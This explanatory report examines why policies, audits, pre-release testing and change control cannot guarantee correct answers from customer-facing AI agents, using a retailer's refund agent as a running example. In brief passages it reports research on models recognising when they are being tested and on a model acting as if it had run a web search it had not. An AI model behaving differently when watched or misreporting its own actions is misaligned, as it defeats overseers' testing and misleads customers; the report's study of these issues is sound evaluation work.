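# Why governance cannot guarantee safe answers from customer-facing AI agents

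## How companies deploy and govern customer-facing AI agents

A customer-facing AI agent is software that answers a company's customers in ordinary language and often also acts on their accounts by looking up orders, changing bookings or paying refunds. It relies on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Two companies are usually involved. The provider supplies the model, and the deployer, which may be a shop, a bank or an airline, offers the agent to its customers.

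Companies mostly control these agents through process, as they do other business risks. They write policies, name owners, assess risks, run tests, approve releases, keep records and audit them. This is usually called procedural governance. Done well, it should make bad replies rarer, but whether it can guarantee good ones depends on how the agent produces its replies.

In finance, at least, only a minority of firms use AI agents to deal with customers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, published a survey of AI use in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, but only 16% used them for automated customer communications. Planned deployments would bring that to 34%. No more than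 9% expected to use agents within the year for sensitive steps such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

### One question, from the customer to the reply

A retailer might give full refunds within 30 days of delivery and store credit from day 31 to day 60. If a customer asks on day 34 whether they can still get a refund for their headphones, the right answer is no, but they can get store credit.

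The deployer's software puts that question after a system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every conversation. Here the system prompt might describe the agent's job, require a polite tone and tell the model to follow the returns policy. The policy may be long and change often, so the software also searches the company's documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the text, a step called retrieval. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide by staff of the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that retrieval gives the system two parts that can fail separately. The search may fetch the wrong document, such as last year's policy, or the model may have the right document and depart from it. Even when the answer is correct, the search may have failed.

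The model then generates text. Some of it is for the customer, and some may be a tool call, which is a request to other software, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The surrounding software runs the request, since the model has no direct access to the order database, and returns the result to the model as text. In the example, one call fetches the delivery date, and the model then writes its reply with "34 days ago" in its input. An agent that skipped the lookup and guessed might still give the right answer, so Badagi and colleagues want testers to check the steps the agent took as well as its reply.

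A content filter, which is a separate classifier, checks the reply for harmful content before it reaches the customer and blocks what it flags. A deployer can also run a filter on the customer's messages. A handoff passes the conversation to a human employee if the filter blocks the reply, the customer asks for a person, or the case falls outside what the deployer lets the agent handle.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) divides such a system into three layers: guardrails, the orchestration of the model, and the surrounding application. Only some parts, such as the order lookup and the refund tool, run fixed code like ordinary software. The filter makes a statistical guess, the search typically ranks passages by similarity, and the model draws its words at random from a probability distribution.

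### Why the written policy is an input and not a rule

That last point needs spelling out. The model produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, which we can call the context $c$. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(i \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

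$T$ is the "temperature", a setting that makes the distribution flatter or sharper. The software draws one token, appends it to the context and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

The returns policy affects this calculation only through $c$. Having "30 days" in the context raises the scores of words that lead towards "no" and lowers the scores of words that lead towards "yes", often by a lot. But an exponential is never zero, so every wrong continuation keeps some probability. Many deployments cut off the least likely tokens before drawing. This removes absurd continuations more reliably than plausible ones, and "Yes" is a very plausible way to begin an answer about refunds. Once the model draws "Yes", every later token is conditional on it, and the most likely continuation may well be a fluent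 explanation of why the refund is available.

Suppose, for illustration, that the context reduces the chance of a wrong answer to this question to 0.2%. A retailer with 50,000 such conversations a month should then expect about 100 wrong answers a month, and nobody can predict which conversations will contain them.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the top-scoring token, which removes most of the variation between runs on identical input. But the top-scoring token can still be wrong, in which case the agent will give the same wrong answer every time. Customers also word their questions differently. Badagi and colleagues note that small changes in phrasing can produce qualitatively different outputs, so repeatable answers to one wording don't ensure the same answer to another.

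The code behind an ordinary website's refund form can include a line that rejects the request if more than 30 days have passed. A programmer can read that line and know how it will affect every customer. The deployer of an AI agent can put the same line in the agent's refund tool, and probably should, because the tool will then refuse a late refund however the request is worded. But the line doesn't control what the agent says, so the agent can still promise a refund that the tool will refuse.

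Badagi and colleagues conclude that these systems "cannot be verified to be correct in the classical sense", and that testers can only evaluate them with growing confidence. Their employer has an interest in companies buying more evaluation, but readers can check this conclusion themselves, since it follows from how the model picks its tokens.

### Harmful replies, hallucinations and policy breaches

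The headphones conversation can go wrong in at least three ways:

- A harmful reply could hurt or abuse the person who reads it. The customer mentions that the battery has swollen, and the agent recommends pressing the case shut and charging it overnight.
- A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. The agent's reply offers members of the shop's loyalty club 45 days to return goods. The shop has no loyalty club.
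- A policy breach is a reply or action that breaks the deployer's own rules, even if it looks harmless and pleases the customer. The customer pleads, and the agent pays a full refund on day 34.

A control that catches one of these failures can easily miss the others. A content filter has a fair chance of catching the battery advice. It will probably miss the loyalty club error, because "45 days" looks like any other statement about returns unless it is compared with the shop's actual documents. The day-34 refund may contain nothing false or offensive for either check to catch.

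Zhou groups bad replies a little differently. His category of factual errors includes omissions of anything a competent expert would consider necessary, so a bare "no" that never mentions store credit would count. He puts harmful content and out-of-scope advice in one category. His example of out-of-scope advice is an assistant in clinical research software that is asked for treatment advice. Its answer could break regulatory limits or institutional policy even if it were technically correct. That looks much more like the day-34 refund than the battery advice, and a filter for harmful content could well let it through, which is a reason to count it as a policy breach. Zhou also lists privacy and security leaks, bias, instability when the system changes, and adversarial misuse, though the last two are perhaps more causes of bad replies than kinds of them.

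### The governance cycle and its standards

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, is voluntary, general guidance on how an organisation should manage risks like these. Its central chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation. The other three apply to particular systems. Mapping means establishing what a system is for and what could go wrong with it, measuring means testing and tracking those risks, and managing means deciding what to do about them and dealing with problems that occur. NIST warns that the actions under these headings "do not constitute a checklist". It added a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

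The framework is now under revision. In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", which keeps the four functions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", and the phrase is less dramatic than it sounds. As OCC (2026) explains in a framework for its bank examiners, US agencies now use it for the technologies they previously called artificial intelligence. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks in the US.)

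The other text is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets these requirements.

For the retailer's refund agent, the cycle would run roughly like this.

1. Owner. One named person answers for the agent, perhaps the head of customer service. Regulated firms may have little choice about this. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters that the regulator would apply its existing rules on senior managers and on duties to consumers to hold bosses responsible, as The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported.
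2. Risk assessment. The team lists what could go wrong and how bad it would be. The OCC suggests grading by consequences and not by technical sophistication: a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may carry more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. On that view the refund tool matters more to the rating than the choice of model.
3. Testing. The team runs the agent on sample conversations and compares the replies with what the policy requires.
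4. Approval. Someone with the authority to refuse looks at the results and signs.
5. Change control. Any later alteration to the system prompt, the documents or the model goes through a recorded, tested and approved change.
6. Monitoring. Staff read samples of live conversations and track complaints.
7. Incident response. The company decides beforehand who can switch the agent off, who contacts the affected customers and who repairs the fault.

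Incident response seems to be the least settled of these. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the findings of a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants from government, industry and academia. The remaining work includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. A retailer whose agent runs on another firm's model would want to know how those responsibilities are divided before its first incident.

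### What an audit establishes

An auditor can check nearly everything in the cycle, including whether the agent has a named owner, whether the test report predates the approval, and whether every change to the system prompt has a matching record. A good auditor will also test a control directly, for instance by requesting a refund on day 34 from a test copy of the refund tool.

The first outcome under NIST's govern function is that the organisation's policies, processes, procedures and practices for AI risk are "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively", as reproduced in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025). Under the "assurance" heading of the OCC's framework, examiners look for evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". Both go beyond whether a policy exists, but they concern the controls, and a control can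 operate exactly as designed while the agent gives a customer a wrong answer.

An audit does not establish that the agent's next reply will be right. The auditor examines steps that people took and past conversations, but the model generates each reply afresh, and the question may be new. The gap between past evidence and future behavior is much wider for a language model than for a conventional payroll program, where it is narrow because the version that passed its tests will do the same thing tomorrow with the same figures.

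A clean audit is still some evidence about the rate of bad replies, since it seems reasonable to expect fewer errors from a company that tests its agent and reads its conversations than from one that does neither.

### Governance that is missing and governance that is complete

People who complain that AI governance doesn't work may mean either that companies haven't built it or that a company can build all of it and still be unable to guarantee safe answers.

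Decent evidence supports the first complaint. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026), an article in the magazine Global Finance, reports a survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries by FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times. In the survey, 99% said their banks used AI in decision-making and 18% said they had operational AI governance. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) specifies that the 18% had "fully operational, embedded" governance processes. It also reports that 42% lacked a defined "kill switch" to deactivate a model that crosses preset boundaries, 26% had no dedicated policy on AI model risk, and only 19% monitored in real time for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.

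The survey covered credit and risk decisions, not customer chat, so 18% is not the share of banks that govern their customer-facing agents well. The figure also counts only banks whose governance is "fully operational, embedded", so the other 82% includes banks with half-finished programmes. The software companies SAS and Microsoft commissioned the survey, and SAS sells risk and compliance products, so it gains if banks decide that their governance falls short.

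The Bank of England and FCA survey, which comes from regulators with no product to sell, found a similar pattern. Among the firms that completed it in full, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Far fewer reported checks that would show whether their systems follow those policies, with only around half reporting ongoing monitoring and about the same share reporting periodic reviews.

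A company can fix all of this with money and staff. A bank without a kill switch can build one.

Even a bank in the 18%, with every step of the governance cycle working, cannot guarantee safe answers. Its agent samples each word from a probability distribution, and the bank's policy makes bad replies less likely without ruling them out. Its tests did not cover every conversation a customer might have. Monitoring may find a bad reply, but usually after the customer has read it, and the kill switch works only once somebody has noticed a reason to use it. A bank that treats every wrong answer as a lapse in procedure will keep adding approval steps that could not have prevented it. But treating every wrong answer as unavoidable would give a bank an excuse never to build controls.

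## What testing before release can and cannot show

The person who approves an agent's release relies mostly on test results. Suppose the retailer's team runs its refund agent through 500 sample conversations and finds no wrong answers. An agent that answers wrongly in 0.2% of conversations, the rate in the earlier illustration, would still have a 37% chance of producing that result ($0.998^{500} \approx 0.37$).

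### How much a clean test proves

Let $p$ be the agent's true failure rate, and suppose the $n$ test conversations are independent of each other. The chance that all of them come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

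$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 500 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6% (3 divided by 500, by the "rule of three"). At that rate, the retailer's 50,000 monthly conversations would include about 300 wrong answers.

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations takes about 30,000 test conversations without a failure. If a person spends two minutes checking each one, that is 1,000 hours of reading, and testers have to start again when the agent changes. A service that handles a million conversations a month could still have about 100 failures in that time.

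The chance of at least one failure in $N$ conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If an agent has a failure rate of one in a million and handles a million conversations a month, the chance of at least one failure in a month is 63%. The expected number of failures is one, but some months will have none and others two or three. Over three months, the chance of at least one failure rises to 95%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same rate and volume to argue that even rare harmful replies will inevitably occur at scale. To demonstrate a rate that low by plain testing, a company would need three million tests without a failure.

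### One attempt and twenty attempts

Repeated attempts at the same task show that some conversations are much riskier than others, so the single value of $p$ used so far does not describe the risk well.

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $\theta$ each time, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-\theta)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \theta^k$$

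Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent with a 90% success rate on some task has a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several times and keep the version that works. A customer asking about a refund usually gets one attempt, and the company needs the agent to succeed for the next customer too, so pass^k is more useful here. Benchmarks report the average of either measure over all their tasks.

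Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured both single-attempt success and pass^20, the share of tasks a model completes correctly in all 20 attempts. They used Thinkingbox, a set of 507 simulated business tasks such as changing a booking, processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. About 40% of the tasks are requests from a company's own staff. Eighteen models attempted each task 20 times, in conversation with a simulated user. A program checked each attempt by comparing the company's database with the correct final state. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on both measures, with 66.50% on a single attempt and 47.53% on pass^20.

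An agent's average success rate does not show how much its reliability varies from task to task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts overall. If all 507 tasks had been equally hard, it would have passed all 20 attempts on a fraction $0.665^{20} \approx 0.0003$ of them, which is less than one task. It did so on 241 because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It never completed 106 tasks, and its success rate on the remaining 160 averaged about 60%.

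Two agents with nearly the same average can therefore be very different to deploy:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have single-attempt success rates about one percentage point apart. GPT-6 Astra would probably be easier to govern, because testers can identify most of the 147 tasks it never completes, and the deployer can send customers who need those tasks to a person. Kimi-K3 completed nearly every task at least once, so a tester who tries each task only once will approve many that later fail.

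The table counts the tasks each model passed in all 20 runs, because the published pass^20 scores are slightly high for some models. Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task passed in 19 of 20 runs still scores 0.36. GPT-5.4 scores 30.6% by this method, although it passed only 25% of the tasks in all 20 runs.

Agents' results also vary between runs on other kinds of work. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 long professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail across runs.

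### Reliability on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents are erratic only when the work is hard, using questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers arranged 544 prompts into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants, for instance with different names or reordered clauses. They ran 18 models six times on every prompt.

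The strictest measure is "family pass^4", the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it attempts each of the four prompts in a family four times. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but only 80.5% to 92.4% on family pass^4. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 68.7% to 18.6%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4 with high reasoning effort and 63.1% with low effort, so a deployer that tests at one setting and then switches to a cheaper one cannot rely on its test results.

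Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs. Testers can catch those failures with a single run, provided they try the right prompt. The other half came from prompts that the model sometimes got right. For each of the top 12 models, in most families with any failure (61% to 85%, depending on the model), the model failed on only one prompt and answered the other three correctly on every run. A correct answer to one wording therefore gives testers limited assurance about the others.

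These failure rates don't apply directly to customer service. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model on a panel had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes about images. The top nine models did better on text-only families, scoring 83% to 97%. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right. But an agent can be inconsistent on easy questions too.

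### What breaks the arithmetic

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent draws from the conversations the agent will have with customers and that the grader notices every failure, but companies rarely meet either condition.

A team that runs 300 questions 100 times each has done 30,000 tests but sampled only 300 questions. If 1% of real questions reliably make the agent fail, there is about a 5% chance that none of them is among the 300. The team could therefore see no failures even with a true failure rate of 1%, which is 100 times the limit of $3/30{,}000$ that would apply if the tests were independent.

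Test questions may also be worded differently from real ones. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests from a standard safety test and had a language model reword each one 25 times, without any trickery. They estimated that Phi-4, a small open model, would answer one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in a million attempts, but 19% of the time with the worst rewording. A tester could have asked the original question thousands of times without seeing a harmful answer. These were small models facing harmful requests, so the effect may well be weaker for a large model answering questions about returns.

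Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary test suites as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results will be misleading. Many of those suites consisted of exam questions and coding problems, which are easy to recognise as tests. A retailer's sample conversations might be harder to recognise.

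Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. In Thinkingbox, the user is another language model instructed to stay patient, stick to one goal and give only facts from a list. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test users who misremember details, change their goals or become uncooperative, all of which real customers do. The simulated users also sometimes departed from their instructions. An automated check of 19,390 of their replies flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags in a sample.

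Tests can also contain errors. τ-bench is a well-known test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports known issues in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. These defects can cause an agent that follows the policy to fail or one that breaks it to pass, so the measured failure rate can be too high or too low.

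A corrected version, τ³-bench, fixes issues found earlier but leaves gaps in coverage. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, used two language models to check which of the airline's rules the simulated customers asked the agent to break. Depending on the model, only 31% or 46% of the rules came up in at least three tasks. An agent could have trouble with one of the other rules without its score changing much. (Results on policy benchmarks themselves are a separate matter.)

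A language model can write 30,000 tests cheaply, but it introduces errors of its own. Koren and colleagues examined the worst-rated tasks in test sets generated this way and found expected answers that included invented steps, skipped a required confirmation or had the agent do something the policy forbids.

Finally, the grader may miss failures. If it catches a share $s$ of them, a clean result only limits the failures it would have caught, and the bound becomes

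$$p \approx \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues reexamined 79,853 failed attempts. In 67% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally, changed something in the database and received no error from its last tool call. A grader that treated those signs as success would catch only about a third of the failures, so $s$ would be about 1/3 and the bound would roughly triple.

Comparing databases is a much better method, but it does not check what the agent tells the user, which matters a lot in customer service. The Thinkingbox grader leaves these messages unchecked on 477 of the 507 tasks, so an agent could pay the correct refund, quote the wrong amount and still pass. Language models can grade the wording, but they also make mistakes.

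Sediqin and colleagues checked 84 recorded passes by re-running the graders on saved work, looking for evidence that the agent had computed its answers, comparing its claims with what had happened, and repeating the runs. Only 19 passed every check. The count is strict, because a pass they could not recheck counted as a failure, but it suggests that a recorded pass shows less than it seems to.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

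At least the sample-size problem has a good reply. Recording only pass or fail loses information. Two questions may both get correct answers today, even though one has a 1% chance of a bad answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. If testers can measure those chances, they may be able to forecast failures they have never seen.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to do this. It works roughly as follows:

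1. For each test question, estimate the probability $p$ of a bad reply. One way is to run the question many times. For most of their experiments the researchers, mainly from Anthropic, used a cheaper method and read off the probability that the model assigned to one particular bad reply.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the number of questions one would have to sample to meet a question that bad.
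4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of questions divides $-\ln p$ for the worst question by the same factor.

Suppose the worst question in 100 gets a bad answer 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 gets a bad answer 1% of the time. If $p$ is the probability of a bad answer, $-\ln p$ has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in questions, it will be 3.1 for the worst question in 10,000 and 2.0 for the worst in 100,000, which means bad answers about 5% and 13% of the time. The team could make this forecast even if all 1,000 test questions had passed when run once.

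Jones and colleagues mostly tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Even so, the forecasts are much more informative than a series of passed tests.

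The method assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution, and that the ten worst test questions already show the pattern of the extreme tail. A different sample of questions could give a different line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, and they point out that users may adapt their questions to the model or put it to new uses. Forecasting therefore helps when there are too few tests, but does little when the tests don't resemble real conversations.

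Later methods need less computation for the first step. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that bad replies become common, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the alteration makes a particular bad reply 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a reply. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They tested the method on harmful replies and on hallucinations, though the hallucination test used only 20 leading questions. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and repeatedly shift sampling towards partial replies that seem likely to end in failure.

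Both methods need access to the inside of the model, which a retailer renting a model from a provider usually doesn't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need this access. It has been used to estimate how likely 12 models are to give replies that consume excessive computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts, so this method also depends on the same-distribution assumption.

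The most direct way to deal with it is to test on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They graded those replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those seen after release. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

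In the worst miss, the team predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. For that release, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, though it did better on most of the behaviours whose rates changed noticeably. Replaying conversations also brings back the sample-size problem, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a million replayed ones.

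A retailer could try this with its own chat logs, and probably should, because OpenAI's main study left out business and API traffic, which would include the retailer's agent. The logs will cover last year's questions and returns policy. A company launching its first agent won't have these logs, but transcripts of customers talking to human staff might be a reasonable substitute.

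## Change control and the changes it misses

A test result describes the agent as it was on the day of the test, so companies rely on change control to keep that result valid. If someone at the retailer wants to reword the refund agent's system prompt, they file a request, the team reruns its sample conversations, and the head of customer service signs off again.

The procedure comes from ordinary software, where it assumes that a program's behaviour changes only when someone changes its code, and that a change has little effect beyond the part that was edited. A programmer who edits the refund form, for example, doesn't have to retest the store finder. Both assumptions have many exceptions, but they hold often enough for the procedure to work.

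Both are much weaker for an agent built on a language model. The retailer rents its model from a provider, which can change the model without touching the retailer's files. The documents and customer questions that make up much of the model's input can change every day. A change meant for one purpose can also affect other answers, because a new sentence about politeness in the system prompt becomes part of the context for every reply, including replies about refunds.

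### Changes on the provider's side

The deployer's software specifies a model by name. The name can be a snapshot, which should always refer to one fixed version, or an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version when it chooses. According to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented model releases in nineteen months.

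When an alias moves, nobody at the retailer files a change request, because nobody there made the change. The provider's engineers know about it beforehand, but the retailer finds out only if the provider announces it and someone reads the announcement. Abraham and Bucknall reviewed the public documentation of nine providers. Eight kept a changelog, but fewer than half documented changes in how existing versions behave, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. Providers can also alter what surrounds the model, such as safety classifiers or request routing, without changing the model's name.

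In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses to which software sends its requests) at 10 providers for changes over more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave its most likely next tokens. These vary a little between requests, so the researchers flagged only large, sudden shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, while 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which were mostly run by hosting companies. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it doesn't show whether the answers got worse.

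*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) tested seven Claude models by hand on 25 programming prompts, running each three to five times through the ordinary web interface. Newer models broke some format rules that a program reading the output would depend on. When a request had missing data, the older Haiku 3.5 produced the structured output, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns. Opus 4.5 wrapped some output in extra metadata.

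Chishti and colleagues also saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect that the provider changed its infrastructure without announcing it. With so few runs, random variation could explain the failure just as well, and they acknowledge that outsiders can rarely tell the two apart.

A model's retirement is easier to anticipate than an update. The provider announces a date, and the retailer has to edit the model's name in its own software, which does produce a change request.

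### Changes on the deployer's side

An edit to the system prompt triggers a change request only if the company treats the prompt as part of the system. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) suggests that financial firms register a hash of each approved prompt, which is a short code computed from its text. Each time the agent runs, software computes the hash of the prompt in use and suspends the agent if it differs from the registered one.

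This would catch an unapproved edit, but an approved one can still do damage that nobody thought to check for. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested two small open models before and after general-purpose rules were added to their prompts. The models had to extract data from text, answer questions from supplied documents, and follow format instructions, with 30 cases for each task. With the added rules, Qwen 2.5 passed 22 extraction cases instead of 4, but only 9 document cases instead of 26. The other model's document score rose slightly, from 19 to 22, so a team could not have predicted the effect on one model from experience with the other.

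A longer "improved" system prompt raised Qwen's passes across all three tasks from 50 to 65 out of 90, but its document score fell from 26 to 16. A retailer whose agent answers from a returns policy cares mostly about the document score, and the total hides that decline. Commey ran each case only once, and the document checks looked for citations and expected words without establishing that the answers were true. Larger hosted models may well be less sensitive to prompt changes. Still, a fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be explained by having only 30 cases.

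Updates to the document store are easier to miss, because the people who make them may not think of themselves as changing an AI agent. The retailer's legal team might rewrite the returns page, perhaps under its own approval process, without knowing that the agent depends on it. The new text goes into the store overnight, and if the old page stays there, the search may fetch either version. The University of Sydney (2026), writing about the Australian supermarket Woolworths' agent, notes that weak grounding in company data can produce outdated prices. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) adds that an answer based on a stale document can look more trustworthy because it comes with a citation. A new page can also change the answers to old questions. A page on Christmas returns, with its longer deadline, might outrank the standard policy when somebody asks about an ordinary refund in March.

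The team or supplier that runs a tool will often have its own change request, with tests that the tool passes. Suppose the order system stops returning a field called "delivered" and returns "dispatched" instead. An ordinary program that looks for the old field will probably crash, and somebody will fix it. The model reads the result as text and may count the 30 days from the dispatch date. A model update can also cause errors when the tool hasn't changed. Badagi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts sending a tool the wrong dates after an update because the new model interprets relative dates differently.

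A new mix of customer questions involves no change to the system at all, so nobody files a request. Suppose the agent gives wrong answers in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and in 5% of conversations about product recalls. If recalls make up 1% of the traffic, the overall error rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 5\% \approx 0.15\%$$

If the headphones' batteries start to swell and questions about recalls rise to 20% of the traffic, the same agent has an error rate of about 1.1%, seven times as high. The product team might notice the problem a few days ahead, and marketing would know about a planned sale, but nobody can predict when a viral post will send thousands of people to the chat to see what the agent will say.

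### Measuring drift between versions

When a team does know about a change, it can run the old and new versions on the same requests and count the differences. Abbas and colleagues define a drift statistic for this:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the mix of requests the agent receives, and $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses, such as answering, abstaining, handing off or taking an action. In practice the team estimates $D$ on a regression set, a fixed collection of requests that it reruns after every change. A very small one for the retailer might look like this:

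| Request | Old version | New version | Same type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on day 20 | Acts: pays refund | Acts: pays refund | Yes |
| "Can I get a refund on day 34?" | Answers: no, store credit | Answers: yes, full refund | Yes |
| "Where is my order?" | Answers: arriving Tuesday | Answers: arriving Tuesday | Yes |
| Swollen battery | Hands off | Answers: charge it overnight | No |
| Question the documents don't cover | Abstains | Abstains | Yes |
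| New address after dispatch | Hands off | Hands off | Yes |
| Complaint about a courier | Answers: sends complaint form | Hands off | No |
| Return without a receipt | Answers: order number is enough | Answers: order number is enough | Yes |

Two of the eight outcomes differ in type, so the estimate of $D$ is 2/8, or 25%. Both versions hand off two conversations, so a manager who watched only the handoff rate would see no change. $D$ is better than the handoff rate because calculating it identifies the requests that someone should inspect. However, it gives the harmless handoff of a complaint the same weight as the dangerous battery advice.

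It also misses the day-34 question. The old version gave the right answer and the new one promised a refund that the policy forbids, but both responses count as "answered", so the request adds nothing to $D$. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend scoring correctness as well.

Randomness complicates the estimate further. If a version chooses outcome $k$ for a request with probability $p_k$, two runs of that same version will disagree with probability

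$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

If an agent answers a certain question 90% of the time and hands it off 10% of the time, it will answer in one run and hand off in the other in 18% of paired runs. A team should therefore compare the old version with itself first, to measure how much apparent drift there is when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one of few works to stress this check, cites baseline figures of 2.8% and 7.0% from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who put the same questions to the same GPT version twice. It also describes a test of ChatGPT-5 in which Kirgis and colleagues used the same model name two months apart and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

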